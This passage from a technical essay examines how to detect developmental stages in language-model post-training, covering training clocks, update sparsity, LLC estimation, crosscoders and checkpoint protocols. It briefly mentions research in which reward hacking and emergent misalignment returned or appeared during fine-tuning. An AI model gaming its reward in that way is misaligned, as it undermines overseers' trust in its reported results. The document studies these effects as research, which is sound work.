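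Reasoning models may not need such a connection, because they can write down an intermediate result and then read it. Combining two skills may then only require using them in the right order, which is much closer to reweighting. Asking the model to answer without writing the intermediate result would show whether it can also combine the skills internally.

The order in which models learn combinations is similarly ambiguous. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of operations. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and also succeeded with shapes they had not seen in training. Stages would produce a recurring order, and success with new shapes suggests that the models reuse parts of solutions. But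 deep trees require more correct choices in a row, so a base model probably produces them less often, and the GRPO equation predicts that rarer solutions take off later. Researchers could test whether structure itself matters by comparing tree shapes that the base model solves equally often.

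## How the timescales differ

Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on how training progress is measured. There are at least four measures: the number of optimizer steps, the amount of data, the distance the weights move, and the change in the model's outputs. During general pretraining, steps and data are nearly interchangeable because the batch size stays the same. In post-training, the amount of progress differs by large factors depending on the measure.

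### Four clocks for one model

The table uses the settings that Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3 Think 7B. Some step counts come from dividing the data by the batch size, and the SFT figure assumes that 45.4 billion tokens covers both passes through the data.

| Part of the pipeline | Steps | Data | Peak learning rate | Ceiling on one weight's movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,413,814 | 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.0003 | 424 |
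| Mid-training | 47,684 | 100 billion tokens | 0.00021 | 9.9 |
| Long documents | 11,921 | 50 billion tokens | 0.00021 | 2.5 |
| SFT | about 43,000 | 45.4 billion tokens | 0.00005 | 2.2 |
| DPO | about 1,170 | 150,000 pairs | 0.00000008 | 0.00009 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,400 | 717,000 answers | 0.000001 | 0.0014 |

The last column multiplies the peak learning rate by the number of steps. With Adam-type optimizers, one step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so the product is a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. A weight would reach that limit only if every step moved it in the same direction by the full peak rate. Real weights keep reversing direction and end up much closer to where they started, especially in pretraining, so the column exaggerates the gaps between pretraining and post-training.

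Even so, the largest break in the table comes after SFT. SFT has nearly as many steps as mid-training and about the same ceiling as training on long documents, while DPO and reinforcement learning have ceilings more than a thousand times lower. Measured by weight movement, SFT belongs with the end of base model training, so a comparison of "pretraining" with "post-training" groups SFT with two stages that are very different from it.

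The fourth clock, change in outputs, has no single unit that works for the whole pipeline, because most tests written for assistants aren't meaningful for a base model. But it clearly doesn't follow the third clock, since DPO has the lowest ceiling in the table yet produced nearly all of the model's gain in programming after SFT.

The number of updates per step also varies. In reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, each batch is split into four, so the 450 steps contain 1,800 updates.

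### A series of checkpoints that covers less than it seems

Step counts can easily mislead, as in OLMo 2, the previous generation. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used base checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B up to step 928,646 and all the released instruct checkpoints, which are spaced every 60 steps from step 60 to step 360. The instruct series could be mistaken for a short record of all of post-training.

It almost certainly covers only RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR for this model used 100,000 answers in batches of 224, or about 450 steps. SFT used 939,104 prompts in batches of 128, or about 7,300 steps for a single pass. Most of post-training therefore happened before the checkpoint labelled 60.

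Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the model's preferences for correct word forms stayed flat across the instruct checkpoints, and concluded that instruction training had no effect on them. But those checkpoints cover only RLVR, so they can't show the effects of SFT and DPO, which came earlier. In one of the study's verb tests, the base model preferred the correct form and the instruct model preferred the wrong one, so that preference did change between the two series.

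### Why a few small steps can matter

Tiny changes to many weights add up if they are coordinated. For example, if a unit computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs (the width of Olmo 3 7B), each +1 or −1, and its weights have size 0.02 and random signs, the sum is typically about $0.02\sqrt{4096} = 1.28$. If training then moves every weight by 0.0001, or half a percent, in the direction that raises the sum for one particular set of inputs, that sum rises by $0.0001 \times 4096 = 0.41$, about a third of its typical size.

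For an unrelated input, the same changes mostly cancel out and shift the sum by about 0.006. A small update can thus have a large effect on the behaviour it targets and hardly any on the rest. The scores of OLMo-2 7B are consistent with this. DPO raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, from 10.2% to 27.9%, while its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, went from 23.6 to 23.5. Training a model to prefer a style of answer evidently takes a much smaller update than teaching it facts.

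### What falls between checkpoints

A gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints is 0.07% of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining but 71% of its reinforcement learning. The climb in DELTA followed a plateau of about 450 steps and would last about 60 steps if the GRPO equation is right. If checkpoints were 60 steps apart, like those of OLMo 2, one or two would fall during the climb. A researcher would see a low score followed by a high one and couldn't tell whether the score had jumped or risen steadily.

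Pretraining checkpoints can be too sparse as well. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to steps 600 to 1,200 in Olmo 3 7B. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list early checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000 and 2,000, so only one falls within that window.

The learning rate also rises from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, so the whole window would fall within this warm-up. If induction heads form at the same token count in Olmo 3 as in Olsson and colleagues' models, they would fail the schedule test in Olmo 3 even though they would pass it in the earlier models. The mechanism would be just as real, but we couldn't separate its formation from the effects of the schedule in this run.

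In SFT, the learning-rate schedule alone can produce an S-curve. Walsh and colleagues give a linear schedule with a warm-up ratio of 0.3, so the learning rate rises over the first 30% of the run and then falls to zero. (A ratio of 0.03 is more common, so this may be a misprint.) If each weight moved in a constant direction at a speed proportional to the learning rate, it would cover 3% of its total distance in the first tenth of the run, 61% from there to the halfway point, and 6% in the last fifth. Any behaviour that depends on distance would seem to have a slow start, a rapid middle and a plateau.

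Plotting results against the running total of the learning rate instead of the step number removes this artefact. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning does not have it because its learning rate is constant.

### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

The total distance doesn't show which weights move. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes DPO and similar methods, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for SFT. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all the matrices rather than concentrated in a few layers.

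The updates were also nearly full-rank, at over 99% of the maximum. Rank counts every direction with any change, however small, so a nearly full-rank update can still owe most of its effect to one direction. The result is therefore compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that one direction per matrix preserves most of the reasoning accuracy.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two runs, freezing the weights that hadn't changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals, and all of their weights matched the originals' to within 0.0001. That tolerance is loose, because under Olmo 3's DPO settings no weight could move that far, and even the starting model would count as identical to the finished one. The scores are better evidence than the weight match that the frozen weights weren't needed.

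Much of the apparent sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so a stored weight changes only after its exact value has moved by about 0.00006. At Olmo 3's learning rate for reinforcement learning, moving that far takes at least 61 steps in the same direction. Olmo 3's DPO run, allowing for warm-up and decay, could move a weight by only about 0.00005 in total, so a weight of 0.02 would appear unchanged.

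*The Path Not Taken* tested this explanation by raising the learning rate, and the sparsity largely disappeared. It also cites work in which most of the sparsity disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits. But even with a stricter test for changed values, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Low precision doesn't fully explain where the visible changes fall, because the training software keeps its running totals in 32 bits. Something else must also make the weights move less in some places than in others.

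According to the paper, reinforcement learning avoids a matrix's principal weights, which are the largest entries when the matrix is rebuilt from only the largest components of its singular value decomposition. Visible updates overlapped with these weights less than expected by chance, and with near-zero weights more than expected. But rounding would produce much the same pattern, because it hides small changes to large weights while leaving them visible in small ones.

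A more informative experiment restricted which weights were updated during training. Updating only weights that were non-principal or small, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced ordinary training. Updating only the principal half changed the model's outputs most slowly, though rounding while the model runs could account for part of that difference.

The location of the updates seems to be settled early. In one run, the rows and columns that had changed most by step 240 were still the most changed at steps 720 and 1,200, even though more weights had changed by then. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model with two different seeds, 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. These results favour a smooth drift that depends on the starting model, although a map of changed positions could miss a new mechanism built from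 weights that were already changing.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a way to predict these locations before training. For each weight $\theta_i$, they measure how sensitive the model's own answers are to it, a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\partial_i \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)^2\Big], \qquad |g_i| \le c\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

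Here $g_i$ is the expected gradient, and $c$ depends on the training signal. In reinforcement learning, $c$ is the typical spread of rewards for a prompt, which is at most 0.5 if rewards are 0 or 1. So a weight that hardly affects the answers the model already gives has a small expected gradient, whatever the reward.

They attribute low sensitivity to many weights affecting all the likely next words alike. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that favours drinks in general raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" together and barely changes the choice between them. SFT on another model's text trains the model on words to which it assigns low probability, which makes $c$ much larger.

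In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest initial $F_i$ gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Training therefore did not require switching to a different set of weights partway through this run. The bound explains the sparsity itself less well, because Adam's rescaling of gradients lets a weight with a small but consistent gradient move as fast as one with a large gradient.

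### How much pretraining came before

The timescales also depend on the model's earlier training. Sun and Dredze's *Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. On some tasks, the benefit of extra pretraining showed only after fine-tuning. A model can therefore make progress in pretraining while its score stays flat, and that progress can later appear as a sudden gain in post-training.

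More pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls catastrophic overtraining. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse after instruction tuning than its checkpoint at 2.3 trillion. The proposed cause is that long pretraining makes a model more fragile, so the same change to its weights does more damage. The theoretical analysis predicts the most damage when the fine-tuning task is a poor match for pretraining, perhaps even if regularisation limits the weight changes.

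Both effects can occur in a simple model. Suppose moving the weights a distance $\delta$ raises the loss on general text by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, where $h$ measures fragility. An early checkpoint has a loss of 2.00 and $h = 0.1$, while a later one has a loss of 1.98 and $h = 0.2$. After a large move of $\delta = 1$, the later checkpoint has a higher loss than the early one, 2.08 versus 2.05. After a small move of $\delta = 0.1$, its loss is still lower, 1.981 versus 2.0005. If this is roughly right, overtraining should cause most of its harm in SFT and much less in DPO or reinforcement learning.

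The same 1,000 steps of SFT needn't represent the same amount of development in two base models. Comparing only two pretraining stopping points is risky, though, because Wen and colleagues found mode-hopping late in pretraining. Testing several checkpoints around each stopping point would show whether a difference reflects the length of pretraining or a chance fluctuation.

Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied the opposite direction by fine-tuning aligned models further. Performance fell quickly towards that of the pretrained model, then declined more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. They attribute it to dataset size, because further training more easily undoes what a model learned from a small dataset than what it learned from a large one. In Olmo 3 Think 7B, the SFT data is less than 1% of the pretraining tokens.

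Rapid reversion suggests that post-training leaves the old mechanisms in place, which is consistent with reweighting. The change from fast to slow decline is weaker evidence of two phases, because a steady fall in log-odds could also produce it. Reward hacking also came back quickly in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, so fast return is not unique to pretrained behaviour. A proper control would compare how quickly a model returns to its pretrained behaviour with how quickly it returns to behaviour it learned in post-training.

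### Spacing and seeds for a fair comparison

Checkpoints should be spaced by how much the model's outputs change on a fixed set of prompts, because matching them by share of the run won't work. The window in which induction heads form would occupy about 0.04% of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, and 0.04% of its reinforcement learning is less than one step. Researchers can't know in advance how quickly the outputs will change, so they should save checkpoints often and discard the ones they don't need.

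Saving a checkpoint every 10 steps is reasonable for reinforcement learning, since it would put about six checkpoints inside a 60-step climb. SFT needs denser checkpoints at the start, because some of the misalignment runs described earlier changed within 10 steps. Pythia's early pretraining checkpoints, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, are a good pattern to repeat after every switch of data or objective.

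Saving checkpoints often takes a modest amount of storage, about 4 terabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model saved every 10 steps for 1,400 steps at 32 bits per weight. The full precision is worth keeping because in bfloat16 a weight that drifts steadily appears to change in jumps. Frequent saving also adds little time in reinforcement learning, where steps are slow. For Olmo 3 32B, a reinforcement learning step took up to ten minutes, compared with about six seconds for a pretraining step.

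Researchers also need the checkpoints saved before any weights were averaged. OLMo-2 7B's base model is the average of three mid-training runs, and the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think 32B combines runs trained at two different learning rates. Averaging moves the weights to a point that no run passed through, and this shift could look like a jump between recipe steps.

The number of seeds needed depends on how many events the proposed sequence contains. If $k$ events happen in random order, the chance that $n$ independent runs all show the same order is $(1/k!)^{\,n-1}$. With two events, such as a gain in routine calculation followed by one in planning, this chance falls below 5% at six runs. With three events, three runs are enough. Walsh and colleagues tried up to four seeds with their final settings, but developers normally release only the best run.

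Ideally, these runs would also start from separately pretrained base models. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used a suitable set of five GPT-2 Small models that differ only in random seed and have public checkpoints. Three of the five failed a verb test that the other two passed, so the seed matters even before post-training begins. A first test of whether any stages recur could give all five models the same post-training, with several data orders and two warm-up lengths, and would take little compute.

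## Whether stage-finding methods made for pretraining carry over

Checkpoints from several seeds are useful only with a measure that can detect stages in them. The measures used to find stages in pretraining depend on conditions that often don't hold in post-training. A flat curve could therefore mean either that post-training has no stages or that the measure no longer works.

### The LLC away from a minimum

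The LLC describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered, and it is defined for one loss at one local minimum. In pretraining the data distribution stays the same, so the same loss can be used for every checkpoint. SFT starts from weights that are near a minimum of the pretraining loss but usually not of the SFT loss. The sampler that estimates the LLC may then find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, as training does.

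The problem appears even in a model with one weight. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, so that the true LLC at the minimum is ½, and let the checkpoint be at $w=0$. With $n\beta=100$ and a pull towards the checkpoint of strength 100, the estimate is −37 because the sampler moves towards the minimum, in effect training the model. A pull 100 times stronger brings the estimate to about −1, but it keeps the sampler too close to its starting point to measure the geometry, so even at the minimum the estimate would be 0.005 instead of ½.

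Large models have this problem even in pretraining. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the usual settings move each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its own size. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the estimate reflected only the pull. They replaced the training loss with the KL divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, whatever objective it was trained on.

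They then compared this geometry with the effect of removing each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs (the other main part of each layer) on a bracket-matching task. Across 154 pretraining checkpoints, changes in a component's average curvature correlated with changes in its causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so rising curvature in one head is weak evidence that the head is acquiring a role.

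To find stages, Hoogland and colleagues looked for places where the LLC stops changing relative to the logarithm of training time. Under this rule, a steady run could appear to start with a plateau. In a run of 1,000 steps, a quantity that rises at a constant rate covers less than 1% of its range between steps 1 and 10, which take up a third of a logarithmic axis. It is also unclear whether training time should be counted from the start of pretraining or the start of post-training.

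### Which loss to measure

Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, define separate free energies for pretraining and fine-tuning around the same checkpoint. With $m$ fine-tuning examples, the free energy for fine-tuning is approximately

$$F^1 \approx m\,K^1(w') + \lambda^1 \log m,$$

where $w'$ is the nearby point with the lowest fine-tuning loss, $K^1$ is that loss and $\lambda^1$ is the LLC for it. The pretraining loss has its own LLC, $\lambda^0$. When a run switches from SFT to DPO, the weights are the same just before and just after the switch, but the LLC for the current objective changes because the loss does. On a single plot this would look like a perfect stage boundary.

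There are at least four reasonable choices of loss:

| Loss | Main use | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Comparing checkpoints across all recipe steps | Post-training can move the model away from a minimum of this loss |
| Loss of the current recipe step | Following SFT or DPO from start to finish | The curve jumps at each switch, and the run starts away from a minimum |
| Regret, or lost reward | Following reinforcement learning | Estimates are noisy, and a model that rarely succeeds has little reward to lose |
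| Divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions | Measuring any checkpoint | It contains no information about whether the model is improving |

Self-divergence is probably the best starting point for studying a whole pipeline, provided that the text stays fixed. But its accuracy term is always zero, so it cannot test the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that connects the LLC with stages. Testing that trade-off also requires the training objective.

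An LLC over the weights of a low-rank adapter covers only changes that the adapter can make, so it shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as an LLC over the full model. The estimate can also depend on how the adapter is scaled. Doubling one of its two matrices and halving the other leaves the model unchanged, but it changes how far the sampler can move each matrix under the same pull toward the starting weights. Researchers could avoid this by merging the adapter into the model and measuring the full weight matrices, but that takes much more compute.

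### Regret and complexity in a gridworld

The most complete extension of the LLC to reinforcement learning comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced the loss with regret,

$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w),$$

where $R(w)$ is the average return of an agent with weights $w$ and $R_{\max}$ is the best achievable average. Their idealised learner gives more belief to weights with lower regret.

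In supervised learning, the learner can score any candidate weights on the same data. In reinforcement learning, the data come from the agent, and an episode that an old policy produced may be one that a new policy would rarely produce. Elliott and colleagues correct for this with an importance-weighted estimate:

$$\hat{G}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i\,g(\tau_i), \qquad \rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_w(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{w_i}(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

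Here $\tau_i$ is an episode that the agent produced with weights $w_i$, and $g(\tau_i)$ is the best expected return from the episode's starting position minus the return the agent earned. The weight $\rho_i$ is the candidate policy's probability of taking the actions $a_t$ after the observations $o_t$, divided by the same probability for the policy that produced the episode. If the candidate policy is twice as likely to produce an episode, that episode counts double. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio.

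They prove that the free energy formula still holds, with regret in place of loss. The preferred policy can therefore change, after enough episodes, from a simple one with high regret to a more complex one with lower regret. The proof requires that no episode earn more than the best expected return from its start, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the model can represent an optimal policy. An intermediate stage would be a local minimum that is not the global one, and for such minima the proof needs a further condition that has to be checked case by case.

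They tested the prediction on an agent that moves a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest, and each extra step reduces the reward by 2%. The agent is a convolutional network that starts from random weights and learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. It typically goes through three stages:

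| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose sharply, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases. The mix of starting positions didn't change during training, so the result passes the schedule test. It also does well on the order test, since 23 of 25 seeds went through all three stages. But agents skipped the middle stage and went directly to the third when the reward fell by only 1% per step and the cheese was deliberately placed in the corner less often.

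Within the third stage, the LLC gradually fell in every run while the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The agent's representation of the same policy seems to have become simpler, a change that would not show up in a reward curve.

The rise in the LLC partly depends on the fall in regret. The estimate equals $n\beta$ times the average return that the sampled agents lose relative to the checkpoint. An agent with a low return can lose little return, which by itself keeps early estimates low. Elliott and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 1,000, so a mean estimate of 329 in the third stage corresponds to an average loss of about 0.33, out of a maximum return of 1. The sampler was therefore visiting much worse agents, not just those in a tiny neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

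Elliott and colleagues show that the LLC is not a linear function of regret, but it could still be a nonlinear one. They provide more convincing evidence by estimating the LLC for the same checkpoints using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Agents in the second and third stages both act optimally in these episodes, so regret cannot distinguish them. The LLC estimate still often spiked or changed slope at the transition between the two stages, though it was much noisier.

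### From a small agent to a language model

The gridworld has 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly and recognise each stage from the full policy. Its agent also started untrained, whereas a pretrained language model begins reinforcement learning with many useful mechanisms, and a rise in reward may reflect only a change in how often it uses them. The opposing staircases seen in the untrained agent therefore may not appear in RLVR, where the policy could improve without becoming more complex.

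A low starting success rate also limits the LLC estimate. If rewards are 0 or 1, regret can rise by at most the current success rate $p$, so the estimate cannot exceed $n\beta p$. On the long plateau in DELTA's programming puzzles, a success rate of 0.01% would limit the estimate to 0.1 at $n\beta=1{,}000$. If the success rate then climbed to 100%, the limit would rise to 1,000. A sharp rise in the estimated LLC during the climb would therefore be weak evidence of a new mechanism. Measuring the LLC with self-divergence on fixed correct programs would avoid this limit.

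Importance weights also work badly for long answers, because each weight is a product of per-token ratios. Suppose the logs of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The effective sample size is then about 8% of the actual sample size for answers of 1,000 tokens, and almost 0% for answers of 10,000 tokens.

Elliott and colleagues avoid this in practice by generating new episodes from the current weights at every step of the sampler. They use 4,800 episodes per step for 6,000 steps in each of five chains, which comes to 144 million episodes for one checkpoint. The reinforcement learning run of Olmo 3 Think 7B used 717,000 answers, about 200 times fewer. A language model may not need as many episodes, but the estimate would have to require far less computation before anyone could plot it over a training run.

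Regret may not be the right objective either. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies the gradient for each prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering that prompt correctly. With large groups, and ignoring the limit on each update, GRPO therefore increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts rather than the average of $p$. Olmo 3 leaves out the division, so ordinary regret suits its recipe better. When another language model grades the answers, a lucky grade could also exceed the best expected score, which would violate the proof's condition.

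### Estimates on language models so far

Most published LLC estimates on language models concern pretraining. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), for example, found that LLC estimates on the Pythia models correlate closely with how far the models can be compressed. This supports using the LLC to measure the complexity of finished base models, but it is not direct evidence about stages in post-training.

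The nearest result in post-training uses susceptibilities, which come from the same sampling procedure. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, studied a reward model that they had trained from Gemma 2 9B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The susceptibility of a quantity $\phi$ to one training pair $z$ is

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\; \ell_z(w) - L(w)\big],$$

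where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ the average loss, and the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained model. If nearby weights that do well on the pair also tend to do well on a benchmark, giving the pair more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss.

Wang and colleagues used this to reweight 74,508 pairs and retrain the model so that it relied less on length and formatting. Accuracy on comparisons where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. But accuracy on harmless requests in the benchmark's safety section fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the right answer had the more elaborate style.

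Sampling around a post-trained model with 9 billion parameters can thus yield information that predicts the results of retraining. But Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of the reweighting by trial and error, and they measured susceptibilities only at one finished checkpoint. DPO's loss is also a negative log-likelihood of preferences, so the natural next experiment is to repeat the measurement at checkpoints throughout a DPO run.

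There seem to be no published estimates of how the LLC changes during a language model's post-training. Timaeus has posted versions of Pythia-1B trained with GRPO, which suggests that someone is preparing the experiment.

### Representation geometry and the choice of text

Effective rank is easier to apply in post-training than the LLC because it doesn't require a minimum or even a loss. It must be measured on a fixed body of text, though. Li and colleagues used web text, which keeps checkpoints comparable but leaves out conversations.

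If each checkpoint is measured on its own answers instead, the text changes along with the model. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and the activations for each kind vary by the same amount along a separate direction. If reinforcement learning shifts the mix from equal shares to 97% for one kind and 1% for each of the others, the effective rank falls from 4 to 1.2, even if every text produces the same activations as before.

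A better design runs every checkpoint on the same three collections: web text, conversations generated by the starting model, and conversations generated by the finished model. If effective rank changes on all three, the representations have probably changed in general. If it changes only when each checkpoint is run on its own answers, the change is in the text the model generates. The chat format should also stay fixed, since special tokens can change the activations a lot.

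### Crosscoders when little changes

Crosscoders work best when checkpoints differ by more than the crosscoder's reconstruction error. Bayazit and colleagues compared pretraining checkpoints that were mostly billions of tokens apart, using 400 million tokens of each model's pretraining data. Neighbouring post-training checkpoints can have almost identical activations on such text. If a crosscoder misses 20% of the variance in the activations and the checkpoints differ by only 1%, representing the difference barely reduces its training loss. The penalty on vector length can also make a strengthened feature look new, as Minder and colleagues showed for chat models.

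Bayazit and colleagues also score features by their causal effect on a task. A feature's score for one of two checkpoints is its absolute effect at that checkpoint divided by the sum of its absolute effects at both. This is more informative than vector length, but it doesn't show how large the effects are. A feature with effects of 0.001 and 0.003 gets the same score for the second checkpoint, 0.75, as one with effects of 0.1 and 0.3. When the differences between checkpoints are small, researchers should report the effects themselves.

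Even a real difference may not recur when someone repeats the run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested this with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the base model, Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded which features in two layers were active together on 500 prompts, kept the 10,000 strongest of these links, and measured the share that two models did not have in common.

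| Training | Links that differ between reruns | Links that differ from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 3.4–3.8% | 5.7–6.1% |
| DPO, 29 steps | 3.0–3.3% | 3.2–3.6% |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 3.5–3.9% | 3.4–3.9% |

SFT clearly produced a reproducible change. The DPO and GRPO models differed from the base about as much as they differed from one another, as would happen if links near the cut-off appeared and disappeared at random. GRPO still improved accuracy on its task, so the measure did not detect whatever caused the improvement. If the effect of a whole run is this hard to distinguish from noise, a single stage boundary within it will normally be even harder to detect.

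Comparison with the base model matters for any feature-based method, because a pattern that was already there can be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO model, the links were concentrated on a few features, and the base model had the same concentration. They also cite work showing that sparse autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. If a separate autoencoder were trained for each checkpoint, many features would therefore seem to change even if the model never did.

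### Principal components of a random path

Another method records a model's weights, or its outputs on fixed prompts, at every checkpoint and plots their path along the principal components, the directions in which they vary most. A turn in the plot is a possible boundary between stages. Hoogland and colleagues cite a warning by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein that neural network loss landscapes are hard to study with dimensionality reduction.

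A random walk shows why. In a space with very many dimensions, the position along the $k$-th component after time $t$ of a run of length $T$ is approximately proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right), \qquad \text{with a share of the variance of } \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The leading component moves steadily in one direction and accounts for 61% of the variance. The next accounts for 15% and reverses direction halfway through the run. Plotted against each other, they form a smooth parabola. This looks like a two-stage process, and it appears with every seed, so it would even seem to pass the order test.

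Researchers can check whether a turning point marks a real boundary by repeating the analysis on only the first 60% of the checkpoints. A real boundary should stay where it was, whereas the turning point of a random walk moves to 30% of the full run, because it always falls in the middle of the window. The check is also useful for smooth, gently curved paths, which can produce a similar turning point.

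### Change detection on outputs

Methods that compare the distribution of answers at successive checkpoints are the easiest to carry over to post-training, because they work with any training objective and need no access to the model's internals. But they detect any rapid change in the answers, including changes unrelated to the behavior being studied. In Arnold and Lörch's study of emergent misalignment, most of the measured shift had little to do with alignment.

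These methods can also flag an S-curve as a transition. The KL divergence between two nearby checkpoints' answers is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the square of the change in log-odds, where $p$ is the probability of some behaviour. If the log-odds rise at a constant rate, the divergence is 25 times larger at $p=50\%$ than at 1%. Under the GRPO equation, where the rise in log-odds also speeds up, it is more than 600 times larger. A detector would find a sharp peak in both cases, although neither involves a new mechanism.

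Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found jumps that may be of this kind. They fine-tuned five models on ten sentences where the right word has a close synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt", and measured the preference for the right word after every gradient step. This preference sometimes jumped in a single step. The jumps remained when low-rank adapters left the token embeddings frozen, so a rearrangement of the embeddings could not have caused them. The paper attributes the discontinuity to the softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities.

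Other parts of the network could have reorganised even though the embeddings were frozen, because the adapters were still changing those parts. But the measure is a weighted sum of probabilities, so steady changes in token scores could produce much of the sharpness. Plotting the difference between the two words' scores at each step would show how much of the sharpness remains unexplained.

### A protocol for one run

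Because each method fails in its own way, a proposed stage needs support from more than one of them. For a single recipe step, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. **Fix the measurements in advance.** Choose the prompts, the texts and the rule for calling something a boundary before looking at the curves. Use one type of hardware throughout, because Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding their feature graphs on a different kind of GPU changed them about as much as a new seed did.
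2. **Train four ordinary runs and four controls.** Give each run its own seed and save checkpoints densely, especially at the start. For SFT, the controls should use the same data mixture, thoroughly shuffled, from beginning to end. This matters most if the ordinary runs present their data in a planned order. For GRPO, shuffle the rewards among the answers in each group, which makes the expected update zero before any limit on its size. Whatever structure remains comes from random drift or from the method.
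3. **Use two measures that can disagree.** One should be the log-odds of fixed answers. The other should come from the model's internals, such as feature activity on fixed text. The LLC and the training loss are a poor pair, because the estimate is calculated from that loss. Subtract any trend shared by the whole model before deciding that one component has changed.
4. **Look for boundaries in two of the ordinary runs and test them in the other two.** Then compare the size of the change at the boundary in all four with the controls. If ordinary runs and controls were really interchangeable, the chance of two completely separate ranges would be at most 2.9%, by a formula that Chen and colleagues give. Comparing runs only with their shared base model is much weaker. Under the same kind of assumption, $k$ runs can't give a p-value guaranteed to be below $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 5% would take 19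 runs.
5. **Intervene at each boundary.** Remove the component or feature that seems to have formed, and compare the damage with that from removing random ones of similar size and activity. Then return to the checkpoint before the boundary and continue training with that component frozen. If the new behaviour appears on schedule anyway, the component was not necessary for it.

In reinforcement learning, the data also change as the model improves. To test whether this feedback causes a stage boundary, researchers can restart training just before the boundary and use only answers saved from that checkpoint. If the boundary disappears, the model needed its own new answers to cross it. The saved answers must include some successes, or the model will have nothing to learn from.

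The causal test is worth running because a reproducible internal change may still not explain the behaviour. Chen and colleagues removed the features whose links SFT had shifted most. At the largest setting, this did 12 times as much damage on average as removing matched random features. They had predicted an effect specific to fine-tuning, but it ran in the opposite direction at two of three settings, and the third setting failed a check on the method. They concluded that SFT had reproducibly changed the model's structure, but did not conclude that it had changed the mechanism.
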